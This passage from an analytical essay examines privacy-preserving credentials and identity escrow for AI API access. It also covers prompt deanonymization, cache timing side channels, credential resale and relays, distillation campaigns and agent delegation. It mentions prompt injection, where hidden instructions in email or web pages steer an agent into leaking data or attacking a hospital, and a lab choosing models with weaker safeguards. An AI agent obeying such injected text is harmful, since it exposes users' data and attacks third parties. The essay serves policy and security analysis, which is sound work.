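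BLAC slows as the ban list grows because users must prove something about every entry. Rosenberg (2024) calculates in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Programmable Anonymity, Moderation, and Reputation* that with four million bans, each proof would be 549 megabytes and take 90 seconds to upload on a 50-megabit connection.

SNARKBlock, which Rosenberg designed with Mary Maller and Ian Miers, divides the list into chunks. Alice's software proves once for each chunk that she is not in it, and saves the proof. For each request, it combines the saved proofs into one short proof and disguises it so that the developer cannot link it to her earlier requests. With four million bans, the combined proof is 130 kilobytes. Rosenberg estimates that a server costing about $10 a day could check at least 35 proofs a second against a list of nearly 17 million bans. A developer receiving 10,000 requests a second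 would need about 290 of these servers, costing roughly $2,900 a day. The developer could need far fewer servers by asking for one proof per session instead of one per request.

New customers must process the whole list before their first request. Rosenberg's software took up to 200 seconds for every 12,000 entries, so a list of four million could take about 18 hours. Customers could skip bans from before they joined, but this would reveal roughly when they joined and so shrink their anonymity set.

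### Accounts stored on the customer's computer

Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *zk-promises*, avoid making customers check the whole list. Alice keeps her own account record, which the developer can change but not read:

1. Her record contains her reputation score and a list of open tickets. A public bulletin board, which the developer can run, stores only a sealed version.
2. With each request, her software creates a new ticket, adds it to the record and gives the developer a copy. It proves that it updated the record correctly, and reveals a serial number that prevents her from going back to the old version.
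3. If the developer later finds that the request was malicious, it posts the ticket on the board with an instruction, such as "ban" or "subtract 3 points".
4. Alice's software checks her open tickets against the board and carries out any instructions. Her later requests must include a proof that it has done this recently, for example in the past 24 hours.

Someone who ignores a ban cannot produce the proof in step 4, so they lose access anyway. The developer can also impose temporary bans or lower the request limit for customers with low scores. It can do all this without learning who the customer is or which other requests they sent.

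On a 2021 desktop computer, proving good standing and checking one ticket took about 0.9 seconds. The server needed 2.8 milliseconds to check the proof and handled 268 requests a second, so about 37 such machines could serve 10,000 requests a second. The data sent with each request totaled less than a kilobyte. These figures come from a prototype, and *Artifact (code) for zk-promises* (2025) warns against using the software for real communications because it is full of security vulnerabilities.

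Tickets expire, and the developer has to choose how long they last. If tickets lasted 24 hours, the developer could not ban the hospital attacker for a request discovered two months later. If they lasted 90 days and Alice sent 40 requests a day, she would have 3,600 open tickets. At about a third of a second per ticket, a full check would take her computer around 20 minutes. With one ticket per session and four sessions a day, the check would take about two minutes.

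Longer-lasting tickets also put Alice's privacy at greater risk. Anyone who seizes or hacks her computer can match its open tickets to requests in the developer's logs. Shih and colleagues think this is unavoidable, because her software has to remember what she did in order to accept a penalty for it. They warn that such systems may be unsuitable for extremely sensitive uses.

Both zk-promises and the blocklists depend on everyone seeing the same list of bans. A dishonest developer could show Alice a list that bans everyone except her, then identify her requests because only she could prove good standing. Users' software can prevent this by comparing a hash of their list with the hashes other users have.

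### Escrow and its rivals compared

| System | Exclude ineligible users | Limit usage | Ban offenders | Identify offenders to the authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZK API usage credits | No, anyone who can pay may join | Yes | No, offenders can pay a new deposit | No |
| Privacy Pass and ARC | Yes, at issuance | Yes | No | No |
| ACT | Yes, at issuance | Yes | Yes, if the developer acts during the request | No |
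| BLAC and SNARKBlock | Yes, at enrolment | Not on their own | Yes, even long afterwards | No |
| zk-promises | Yes, at enrolment | Yes | Yes, until the ticket expires | No |
| Identity escrow | Yes, at enrolment | Only with scoped pseudonyms or another addition | Yes, after unmasking or tracing | Yes |

The entries on exclusion assume that a reliable identity checker decides who can join, and those on bans assume that an offender cannot get a second credential. No system in the table would stop an attacker from using another developer's model. SNARKBlock lets services combine their ban lists, so several developers could shut the same person out, but a mistaken ban would then shut an innocent customer out of all their models.

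I think these penalties are better than escrow for most misuse, because developers can act on weaker evidence and correct their mistakes. If a classifier wrongly flagged 10,000 people, each could lose a few reputation points, which the developer could later restore. Even a wrongly banned customer would stay anonymous.

These penalties are much less useful against someone who has already done serious harm. If a developer traces stolen hospital records to an anonymous request, it can ban the sender, but it cannot find and warn the sender's other victims. Police cannot question the attacker or seize the stolen records. An attacker who expected to need the model only once would lose little from the ban.

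A developer could combine the two approaches by requiring both a zk-promises ticket and an encrypted identity with each request. It would handle ordinary misuse itself and refer only serious crimes to the trace party. It might have to delay the ban in those cases, because the offender's software would read the instruction on the bulletin board and could alert the offender before the police arrived.

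## What prompts, payments and network traffic reveal

Identity escrow and the systems without a trace party all hide Alice's name but leave her prompts readable. In the discussion below *ZK API Usage Credits*, one commenter called the problem unsolvable because a long-term user's prompts will identify the user. Another replied that payment and content are separate layers, each needing its own protection: "You don't reject HTTPS because browser fingerprinting exists." How far the objection holds depends on what Alice types, how she pays and how she connects.

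### Names and clues in the text

Ken Liu and Erik Chi, who built an anonymous chat service called Open Anonymity, distinguish two kinds of sensitive prompt in Brave's *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*. A question about where to get antidepressants in Palo Alto is sensitive only if the reader knows who asked it, since many people there might ask the same thing. Someone who pastes a CV into a chat and then uses it for an hour of therapy has identified themselves, so removing the account details does little to hide who they are.

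API customers often send information that identifies them. Contracts name the parties and letters end with signatures. A file path on Alice's computer may contain her username, and a code repository's history normally records the name and email address of whoever made each change. A coding agent that reads this history passes it to the model developer. Even without names, a private repository is distinctive. If Alice sends the same 200 files on Monday and Tuesday under different pseudonyms, the developer can link the two days.

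Prompts can identify a user even after the obvious identifiers are deleted. Pham and colleagues removed usernames, repository names, file paths and web addresses from coding conversations and still matched at least half of the users to their earlier conversations. Their software turned each conversation into a list of 3,072 numbers representing its content, then looked for the most similar conversation by a known user. Rewriting every prompt in a uniform style made little difference, partly because one match was enough to identify a user.

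This attack needs earlier conversations under a real name, which a developer has for every customer who switches from an ordinary account to escrow. New customers would be safer. But Pham and colleagues also grouped anonymous conversations by author, making many mistakes but doing much better than chance. A developer could therefore link some of a customer's daily pseudonyms without knowing the customer's name.

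### Identifying authors from their writing

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, used a knockout tournament to find texts by the same author. To match an anonymous peer review, they first ran a quick search for the 2,000 most similar reviews among tens of thousands. A language model then compared these in groups of ten and kept the two from each group most likely to share the review's author, which reduced the candidates to 400, then 80, then 16. They ran five tournaments with different groups and added up the scores.

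*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* tested AI agents that searched the web for the person behind a pseudonymous profile, at $1–4 per profile. The profiles came from people who had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, with the identifying details removed. These people were probably easier to identify than people who try to stay hidden. The agents also identified 9 of 33 scientists from transcripts of interviews with an AI, which are more like chat logs than the profiles are.

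In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed Claude Fable 5.2 a single text and asked who wrote it. Without searches or other writing samples, the model had to rely on what it had learned in training.

| Study | Texts | Possible authors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Zhang | Peer reviews, 25 test cases | Authors of tens of thousands of reviews | Match in the top 5 for 28%, in the top 20 for 44% |
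| Zhang and Zhang | Blog posts | 1,500 people | Match in the top 5 for 74%, in the top 20 for 94% |
| Zhang and Zhang | Work emails | 174 people | Match in the top 5 for 74%, in the top 20 for 88% |
| *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* | 338 Hacker News profiles | Anyone on the web | Correct name for 67%; 90% of the names given were right |
| Desai and colleagues | 15,136 peer reviews | No list | Correct name for 55% |
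| Desai and colleagues | 2,000 of those reviews | List of 3,672 names | Correct name for 76% |
| Desai and colleagues | Reddit comments | No list | Correct username for 31% |

Weaker models do much worse. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026), the best of three open models picked a text's author correctly 43.3% of the time from a list of three names and 8.0% of the time from a list of 15. Random guessing would score 33% and 7%.

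Fable 5.2's success depended on how much of a person's writing it had probably seen. It correctly identified who wrote 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in that forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by those with none. Guesses with a reported confidence of at least 25% were right 87% of the time, so a developer could discard those below that threshold and mostly trust the rest.

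Prompts are harder to attribute than reviews because they are short. In the data Pham and colleagues used, general chat users wrote a median of 45 words per conversation and programmers wrote 58. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. A long-lasting pseudonym makes attribution easier because it links many short prompts to the same user. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) found that as an AI agent saw more of a user's activity, it inferred more personal details and the risk of unmasking rose.

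The jump from 55% to 76% also matters for escrow because the identity checker holds a list of everyone enrolled. A developer with that list could narrow its search in the same way, even though the list does not show who sent what.

Alice could have a small model on her own computer reword her prompts. When Desai and colleagues tried rewording, the success rate of another model, Claude Opus 5.5, fell from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments, and from about 41% to 15% on a separate set of peer reviews. But rewording can't disguise a repository, and rewording a contract could spoil the task.

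### Cards and internet addresses

Alice is easier to identify if she pays by credit card. If each request draws on a balance she tops up with her card, the developer can look up her name in its billing records.

Blind-signed tokens break the link between payments and requests. If Alice pays $100 by card for 1,000 tokens, the developer knows that she bought them but not which requests she spent them on. Cryptography Engineering's *Anonymous credentials: an illustrated primer* (2026) explains that this separation must hold even if the same company issues and accepts the credential. A developer could therefore sell its own tokens and still invoice business customers, because an invoice would record only the purchase.

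Careless spending can link tokens back to their buyer. If Alice is the only person to buy tokens on a Sunday night and someone starts spending new ones a minute later, the developer can guess that it is Alice. It would help if the developer sold tokens in bundles of one size and customers waited before using them. Alice could also buy prepaid credit from a company that relays prompts, but that company would then have her card record. Phreeli's *Double-Blind Armadillo* describes how a phone carrier similarly uses blinded tokens to keep customers' identities, payments and phone use separate.

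Alice's internet address is another identifier, and her internet provider can usually match it to a subscriber. Pham and colleagues sorted 172,509 conversations into 25,357 presumed users by hashed internet address, preferred browser language and type of browser software. A developer could do the same with escrowed requests.

A relay hides Alice's address from the developer, but if the relay can read her prompts, the company running it could build a profile of her instead. Two relays run by different companies are safer. The first company can see her address but not her request, and the second passes the request to the developer without learning her address. The two companies could still link her requests to her address by pooling their records. Apple's relay service splits the work this way. OONI's *Probe Security Without Identification* lists Apple's service and Google One's VPN as examples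 of blind signatures in use.

### Timing and caches

The former Hugging Face engineer who commented on *ZK API Usage Credits* argued that a developer could link anonymous requests using measurements from its servers. It can record the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in each answer, the delay before the first token and the total time. Many servers also have a small model draft text for the large model to accept or reject, and the acceptance rate varies with the subject. He argued that over many requests these measurements would cluster by user. He reported no test of this on AI customers, but pointed to a method that matched traffic flows in the anonymity network Tor with about 96% accuracy.

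He also cited a flaw in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. vLLM saves its calculations for the beginnings of recent prompts and answers sooner when it can reuse them for a new prompt that begins the same way. If a doctor had typed "Maria Lopez has diabetes", another customer on the same server could send "Maria Lopez has" followed by various diseases and see which version got the quickest answer.

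OSV's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching* reports that when the first eight tokens matched, a randomly chosen saved prompt looked faster than a randomly chosen unsaved one 99% of the time. When only the first token matched, the figure was 57%, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. NIST's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) records that vLLM version 0.9.0 fixed the flaw, which the advisory had rated as low severity.

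I think this is weak evidence that a developer could link Alice's requests by timing. The flaw let one customer test guesses about another's text, but the developer can already read both prompts and see that they begin the same way. Timing would matter more if the developer couldn't read them.

The obvious defence is to give each customer a separate cache, but then the server must know which requests come from the same customer, so the cache label becomes a pseudonym. Alice's software could instead choose a new label for each conversation. This would reveal little extra, because the software resends the conversation's earlier messages anyway.

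Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, found that separate caches also slow the service, increasing the typical wait for the first token by about 45% on a medium-sized model under moderate load. Their alternative keeps a shared cache and checks for someone trying many continuations of the same sensitive prompt beginning. It then delays the answers so that saved prompts appear as slow as new ones. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) instead isolates only the beginnings that customers reuse suspiciously.

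The engineer's proposal to charge fixed prices for a few sizes of answer would also make requests look alike. Customers would choose an answer limit of 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens and a similar size class for the prompt, and the server would pad the results. Someone who needed 600 tokens would pay for 1,024, and this waste accounts for the extra 20–40% he estimated. Four classes each for prompts and answers would give 16 combinations, and a customer who regularly used a rare one would still stand out.

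### Agents, memory and connected accounts

A chat service can summarise each conversation and add the summary to a profile of the user, a practice Brave's guests consider especially dangerous. If the developer stores this memory, Alice needs a lasting pseudonym so that the developer can find her profile. If her own computer stores the memory and attaches it to each request, a note such as "lives in Ghent, has twins, is appealing a planning decision" would link her requests even if she changed pseudonyms every day.

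Connected accounts reveal more, because an agent that reads Alice's email sees her name on almost every message. The software around a model can also reveal who the user is. When Desai and colleagues asked Anthropic's coding agent who had written a text, it quoted the account holder's email address, so they ran most of their tests through the plain API. Software for escrowed access would have to leave such details out of what it sends to the model.

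Liu suggests dividing the work between two models. One runs on Alice's device or a protected server and has access to all her personal information. It answers most questions itself and sends a frontier model only what a particular task requires.

The cryptographer Matthew Green doubts that agents will be so discreet. In Cryptography Engineering's *The future of Siri*, he imagines an agent that plans a business dinner and uploads thirty detailed facts about the guests to get a better restaurant recommendation. A stranger could also send Alice an email with hidden instructions that trick her agent into revealing private information.

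### Hiding the prompt as well

Confidential computing lets a model answer prompts that the server's operator cannot read. The server's chips keep a program's memory encrypted and sign a statement of which software is running. Alice's device checks the statement, then encrypts her prompt so that only that software can decrypt it. Apple launched a service of this kind in 2024, Google in 2025, and Meta in 2026 for AI chats in WhatsApp. Apple has announced that Siri will use Google's Gemini models through such systems.

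Green thinks they are probably good enough to keep Apple and Google from reading users' data. But in October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD servers with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which a data centre's operator has. Purely mathematical methods of computing on encrypted prompts would avoid this weakness, but Pham and colleagues think they require too much computation for normal use.

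With escrow and confidential computing together, the developer would see neither Alice's name nor her prompts. It therefore couldn't have a person review a suspicious conversation, notice the same attack coming from several customers, or search its logs after a hospital reported a break-in. Without readable prompts, it would have no evidence to show the trace party.

### Monitoring inside the protected environment

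A classifier could run beside the model in the protected environment and block dangerous requests without showing them to anyone. Alice's device could check that the approved software was running, and she would lose little privacy. But blocking a request doesn't help investigators find an attacker whose earlier requests got through.

The environment could instead release flagged conversations to human reviewers with the encrypted identity attached. RECAP's protected hardware similarly identified users only after a violation. At the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's improved weapons classifiers, a developer receiving 10,000 requests a second would release 432,000 exchanges a day, almost all of them presumably innocent. Releasing only conversations with several flags would reduce that number but miss attacks split into small steps.

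To help investigate crimes discovered later, the environment could store encrypted conversations for, say, 90 days. After the hospital attack, investigators would submit the malicious code, and a search program inside the environment would release only the conversations that had produced it. Because the same program could search for criticism of a president, the holders of the trace key would need to approve each search, as they would each unmasking.

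Users would also have to trust the classifier. The chips can prove which program is running but not that its rules are reasonable. If the developer hid the rules from attackers by keeping them secret, users couldn't tell whether the rules also covered political speech. An independent auditor could inspect the program and publish its hash, so that Alice's device could confirm that the server was running that program. But a government could still order the developer to change the rules. Green argues that a helpful private agent and a government spy differ mainly in how they are prompted.

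### Who is still protected?

Hiding a user's name protects best against people who aren't looking for anyone in particular, or who search for a person's history by name. One commenter on *ZK API Usage Credits* described someone who asks an AI about a local restaurant and later asks how to overthrow the Iranian government. If the requests are unlinkable and neither contains other clues, the provider can't add both to one profile.

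A lawyer in a divorce case might demand everything Alice has asked a model. If she has an ordinary account, the developer can search for her name and hand over the results. With escrow, the developer has no records under her name, and guessing which ones are hers would produce poor evidence. For example, suppose 1,000 general chat users have histories under their names with the developer and another 1,000 don't. At the error rates Pham and colleagues reported, their attack would correctly identify about 100 users in the first group and assign wrong names to about 100 in the second.

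A thief who stole the logs would face a similar problem. At $1–4 per profile, using agents to investigate ten million customers would cost $10–40 million. The thief could spend less by investigating only the profiles that mentioned wealth or scandal, or by asking a model about single texts instead. The cost will therefore protect customers less as models improve.

Identifying a writer is much easier with a short list of suspects. When Zhang and Zhang tested their method on blog posts, its first choice was right 95% of the time with two possible authors and 75% of the time with five. A government trying to find out which of five officials had asked a model about leaking a document would have such a list.

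Pseudonyms also give little protection to people who publish a lot under their own names, upload personal documents or connect an agent to their email. Programmers like Alice are among the most exposed, because their repositories identify them even when their writing doesn't. A student who asks her tutoring app one short question about acids is much better protected.

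## Shared, sold and stolen credentials

When the trace party opens the request used in the hospital attack, it learns whose credential signed the request. If the credential is Alice's, the police still do not know who wrote the prompt. A thief may have copied the credential from her laptop, she may have rented it to a stranger, or her company may have passed on a customer's prompt.

Non-frameability stops other people from producing Alice's signature without her key, but it does not protect her from a thief who has the key, because the thief's signatures are genuine. Attackers who know that a trace party can identify them have the most reason to use someone else's credential. Borrowed credentials could therefore account for most of the requests that investigators want to open, even if only one request in 1,000 used one.

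Unmasking therefore identifies the account holder, whom investigators can question. That person may have sent the requests, lent the credentials to someone else or reported them stolen.

### The proof proxy attack

A customer can sell access without handing over his credential. Mishra and colleagues call this a proof proxy attack: a malicious user presents his own credential on behalf of other people. Suppose Carol is on a sanctions list and Bob is not:

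1. Carol writes a prompt and sends it to Bob's server.
2. Bob's software uses his secret to compute a proof for that prompt, and encrypts his registration number for the trace party.
3. Carol attaches the result to her prompt and sends both to the developer.
4. The developer confirms that an eligible customer signed the prompt, and answers Carol.

Carol never learns Bob's secret, so she has to pay him again for her next request. Every check succeeds, because the proof shows only that someone who knows the secret took part, not who wrote the prompt.

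If Bob served 500 buyers through an ordinary account, the developer would see one customer working at all hours in a dozen languages. With unlinkable proofs, the same requests would look like they came from 500 customers. A daily pseudonym would expose Bob's volume, but with only ten buyers each sending 40 requests a day, he would look like one busy programmer.

The forensic trail that Mishra and colleagues designed would identify Bob once someone detected the misuse, but he might know Carol only as a username. They also warn that governments worried about credential lending may settle for less private designs, such as credentials issued in batches.

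### What the countermeasures cost

A thief can't copy Alice's secret if it is kept in a chip that never releases it. Malware on her computer could still use the chip to sign requests, unless she had to touch a button each time. Bob could leave his chip plugged into the server that answers on Carol's behalf.

Slamanig points out that binding a credential to hardware does not stop people from lending the device, and mentions a proposed token that displays its holder's photograph. A guard at a door could compare the photograph with the visitor's face, but a developer could not do this over the internet. Another proposal divides the credential among several devices, so that Alice might need any two of her phone, laptop and tablet to use it. This would protect her if someone stole one of them, but it would not stop Bob from sharing his own credential, because he has all of his devices.

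Hardware also makes access less convenient. Alice would have to buy a key, keep a spare and enrol again if she lost both. She could not touch a button for every request from a coding agent that sends several a second. The secure chips in most phones do not support the pairing-based mathematics behind BBS credentials, though Mishra and colleagues also built their prototype on a curve that suits existing hardware.

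A live face check at the start of each session makes casual lending harder, because the enrolled person has to be present. Bob could still pass the check and then let Carol use the session. The Alan Turing Institute's *Generative AI and the Rise of Credential Fraud in Digital Public Infrastructure* (2025) covers face morphing, which blends photographs of two people so that both may match one document.

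Honest users would fail some of these checks. If the software wrongly rejected 1% of attempts and Alice started four sessions a day, she would fail one about every 25 days. If the identity checker ran the face check, it would learn when she started each session and could compare those times with the developer's logs. Matching her face on her own device would avoid this, but the developer would then have to trust the device.

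Limiting each person's usage reduces how much access they can lend or sell. If every credential allowed 100 requests a day and Alice used 40, she could sell at most 60. OpenAI's rule that each person may verify only one account has a similar effect. Low usage limits would frustrate programmers whose agents send thousands of requests, and a one-account limit could force people to mix their work and private use.

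Another approach makes a credential dangerous to share. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's 2001 system could be set up so that anyone who gave away one credential also gave away all their others, or the key to something valuable outside the system, such as a bank account. A deposit that anyone with the secret can claim also deters sharing. These measures discourage copying but not a proof proxy attack, because Bob keeps his secret. They also make theft much worse for an honest victim, who could lose her savings along with her access to a model.

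A deposit that the developer can destroy after a violation would deter Bob, since he would lose it if Carol broke the rules. But it would also punish Alice for what a thief did with her credentials.

### The relay market

Companies and individuals already sell access on a large scale through other people's accounts. A relay, or "transfer station", pools accounts with AI developers and gives its own keys to paying customers, so the developer sees the relay but not the customers.

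*80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security firm Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and later counted more than 80,000. The 10,867 relays were spread over 457 networks, so blocking a few hosting companies would not have removed them. In one cluster of 304 relays, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong uploaded about 14 terabytes over eight days. These figures do not show how many people use relays, because one operator can run many servers and one address can serve a whole office. Team Cymru could not read the prompts, so it could not tell how much of the traffic was abuse.

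Much of the demand comes from people who cannot buy access directly. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes about six resellers in one Beijing office building who take payment in yuan and forward requests through accounts registered abroad. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the code behind 187 academic papers used 17 "shadow APIs", its term for undocumented services of this kind. Conferences and journals had accepted 116 of those papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where developers restrict access. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services.

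Relays are also cheap. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) lists ten whose median prices were 94% to 98% below the developers' prices. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* attributes such prices partly to stolen credentials and to sellers who substitute another model for the one advertised. Zhang and colleagues also found signs of substitution when 11 of the 24 endpoints they tested failed a check of the model's identity.

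Any identity check is weaker if people can buy their way around it at these prices. After Anthropic began asking for documents, some sellers reportedly started paying people in poorer countries a few dollars each for photographs and identity papers. Under escrow, the trace party would recover the name of someone who had sold their photograph and papers and had never used the model.

### Stolen keys

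An API key is a string of characters that works for anyone who has it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, who took AI keys from organisations they had broken into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other targets, including a French retail chain. If Anthropic had used escrow, unmasking the user behind those requests would have identified the organisation whose key was stolen rather than the attackers.

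Criminals look for such access systematically. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions against AI systems between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. Because the targets were decoys, these figures do not show how many real keys the attackers obtained. In August, Microsoft (2026) described three compromises of AI systems and listed developers' keys among the assets at risk. A gateway, the server through which a company's staff and software reach several models, can hold keys for all of them.

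Escrow could make this kind of theft harder if it replaced plain keys with credentials held in hardware. A credential stored as an ordinary file would be as easy to steal as a key. Replacing keys often also helps. The seven-day limit in Anthropic's cybersecurity programme would have cut off an intruder who had access for three weeks after the first week, unless the intruder could also steal the new key.

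### Fraudulent-account campaigns

The largest disclosed campaigns aimed to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges. One relay network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them, and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

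In September Anthropic published figures for five later campaigns:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
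| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly 12 times the February total, though better detection may explain part of the increase. The counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, including every company in the table except Xiaomi.

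At its peak, Alibaba's operation sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or about 860 per account. With a limit of 100 requests per person per day, it would have needed 30,000 enrolled people. Paying each of them a hypothetical $10 would have cost $300,000, which a large company could easily afford. But if the identity checker could recognise returning applicants, a banned person could not enrol again, and recruiting tens of thousands of people in secret would be difficult.

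Escrow would also remove some of the evidence that exposed these campaigns. Anthropic traced the February accounts to particular companies partly by comparing IP addresses and request metadata. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers, cloud companies and services that combine several models correlate activity across their platforms. Unlinkable credentials and hidden IP addresses would make this correlation much harder.

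### When a company resells access

Legitimate businesses also send other people's prompts, as Alice does with her chemistry tutoring app. What the trace party can recover depends on who holds the credential and who signs.

| Arrangement | Who holds the credential | Who signs the request | What the trace party can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice uses the model herself | Alice | Her software | Alice's name |
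| Alice's app uses one business credential | Alice's company | Her server | The company, which must identify the user from its own records |
| Each app user enrols | The user | The user's device, with a second signature from Alice's server | The user and the company |
| A hidden relay forwards requests | A stand-in, a front company or a theft victim | The relay | The stand-in, front company or victim |
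| An agent works for Alice | Alice, who gives the agent a limited key | The agent | Alice and the key she gave the agent |

If Alice's company holds the only credential, the trace party can give the developer only the company's name, and investigators must then ask the company which user sent the prompt. As with OpenAI's safety identifiers, this fails if Alice does not know who her users are. A developer could therefore require resellers to check who their users are and keep records for as long as the developer keeps encrypted identities. Alice would then hold a file linking people to their prompts, which escrow was supposed to avoid.

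Enrolling each user separately would keep that file from her, but a student might abandon the app if required to show a passport before asking about acids. The app could require a user's own credential only for requests that needed a restricted capability.

Checking a reseller's company registration may not lead investigators to the real customer. Anthropic says MiniMax ran a relay through a shell company that did not disclose the connection. An identity checker might have found the shell company's papers genuine and issued it a credential.

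People sometimes don't know which developer will receive their prompts. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days from customers who believed they were using Moonshot's own Kimi model. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data about a single person. Unmasking the sender of such a request would have revealed the name behind one of Moonshot's fraudulent accounts, but only Moonshot could have identified the customer.

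### Who wrote the prompt?

A relay can also alter the instructions in a request or choose another model, because it decrypts each request before forwarding it. The customer usually cannot see what the relay sent (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *What the Middleman Delivers*). Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays, and five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service counted for identical requests. Those relays may have added hidden text or merely inflated the count, but the researchers could not tell which.

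Investigators therefore can't assume that a dangerous sentence in the developer's logs came from the customer. Legitimate apps also add text. For example, Alice's server puts several paragraphs of tutoring instructions before each student's question. If the student signed only the question, the signature would not match the longer prompt the developer received.

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes signed receipts that could help. Each trusted intermediary signs a statement that it received one request and turned it into another, and the service signs a statement linking the request to the answer. If the student's signature covered the original question and Alice's receipt covered the changes, investigators could work out who added the dangerous sentence. The receipts do not identify users, so they would supplement an escrow credential. They would not help with a relay that nobody trusts to sign honestly.

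### When an agent acts for someone

An AI agent can send hundreds of requests while its user is asleep. If Alice gives it her full credential, the trace party can't distinguish the agent's requests from her own, and a thief who takes over the agent can do everything the credential allows.

Alice could instead use her credential to sign a temporary key for the agent, valid only until midnight, for up to 500 requests and for ordinary coding. The agent would sign its requests with this key and prove that an enrolled customer had authorised it, without naming her. After unmasking, investigators would know that the request came from that agent. The developer could also ban the agent's key without cutting off Alice. However, requests made with the same temporary key would be linkable, unless the agent used a more complex credential that also hid the key.

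None of this would show what Alice intended. She might have told the agent to check her own website for flaws, and a hidden instruction on a web page might have made it attack the hospital instead. Alice could offer the agent's log as evidence, but she could have edited it. If the developer signed a receipt for each exchange, the receipts would prove what the agent had sent to the model and received back. That would include the page with the hidden instruction, if the agent had passed it to the model.

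Responsibility becomes harder to assign when Alice's agent hires another company's agent to do part of the work. If the second agent signs with its own company's credential, the trace party identifies the company and has to find out whom it was working for. If it signs with a more restricted key derived from Alice's, the trace party identifies Alice, who may never have heard of the company. A request could carry both signatures so that investigators can see who authorised the work and who carried it out.

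### Moving to open-weight models

Determined attackers may avoid all these checks by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. They don't need a credential, and the developer doesn't receive their prompts.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The research group Epoch AI estimated a longer gap in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). If these gaps persist, a capability that a developer restricts in January may become available without any check sometime between April and August.

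A few months can still matter. When a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, a hospital can use that time to find and fix flaws in its own software before attackers have an equally capable model. This helps only if the hospital installs the fixes, because attackers do not need the latest model to exploit a flaw that the hospital has ignored for two years.

Running a large open-weight model also takes effort. Someone has to buy or rent several expensive chips and set up and maintain the software, or find a hosting company that does little to check its customers. This would be little trouble for a state intelligence service. It might deter a less skilled criminal, though ready-made tools and services will reduce the effort required.

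The relay market suggests that open-weight models are not yet a full substitute. People in China can download Kimi for free, yet many pay relays for Claude. Most of them probably want help with programming, so their choices are weaker evidence of what attackers need. But Anthropic's September report describes spies and extortionists who used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, although they could have used open-weight models.

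The same report contains a clear case of displacement. Researchers at Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because its safeguards degraded the results. They switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. Fable's safeguards denied Zhipu its first choice but didn't stop the copying. The substitutes were also closed models, so identity checks could still have applied.

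Displacement weakens some uses of escrow more than others. Once open-weight models match a restricted capability, excluding people from the closed version prevents little harm, and the developer should consider dropping the check. Unmasking can still help solve a crime committed with the closed model, even if the offender could have used an open-weight one.

The gap may also depend partly on identity checks. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that distillation significantly shortens how long Chinese companies take to develop models, and several of those companies release their models' weights. If per-person limits made fraudulent accounts scarcer, open-weight models might take longer to catch up.

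## What earlier escrow and real-name systems show

Identity escrow has no track record with AI models, but other services have hidden people's names while someone kept the means to recover them. Their histories show who requests those names and what happens when they leak.

### One man's list in Finland

From 1993 to 1996 Johan Helsingius ran anon.penet.fi, a Finnish service that let people send email and post to internet discussion groups without showing their addresses. It replaced each address with a number, such as an12345, and kept a database matching every number to a real address so that replies could reach the sender (*Johan Helsingius Gets Injunction in Scientology Case*, 1996). Helsingius controlled the database, which made him the only trace party.

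In February 1995 Finnish police came to Helsingius with a search warrant. The Church of Scientology had complained that a user had posted a file stolen from one of its computers. The police first wanted the identities of all the users, but he persuaded them to take only one.

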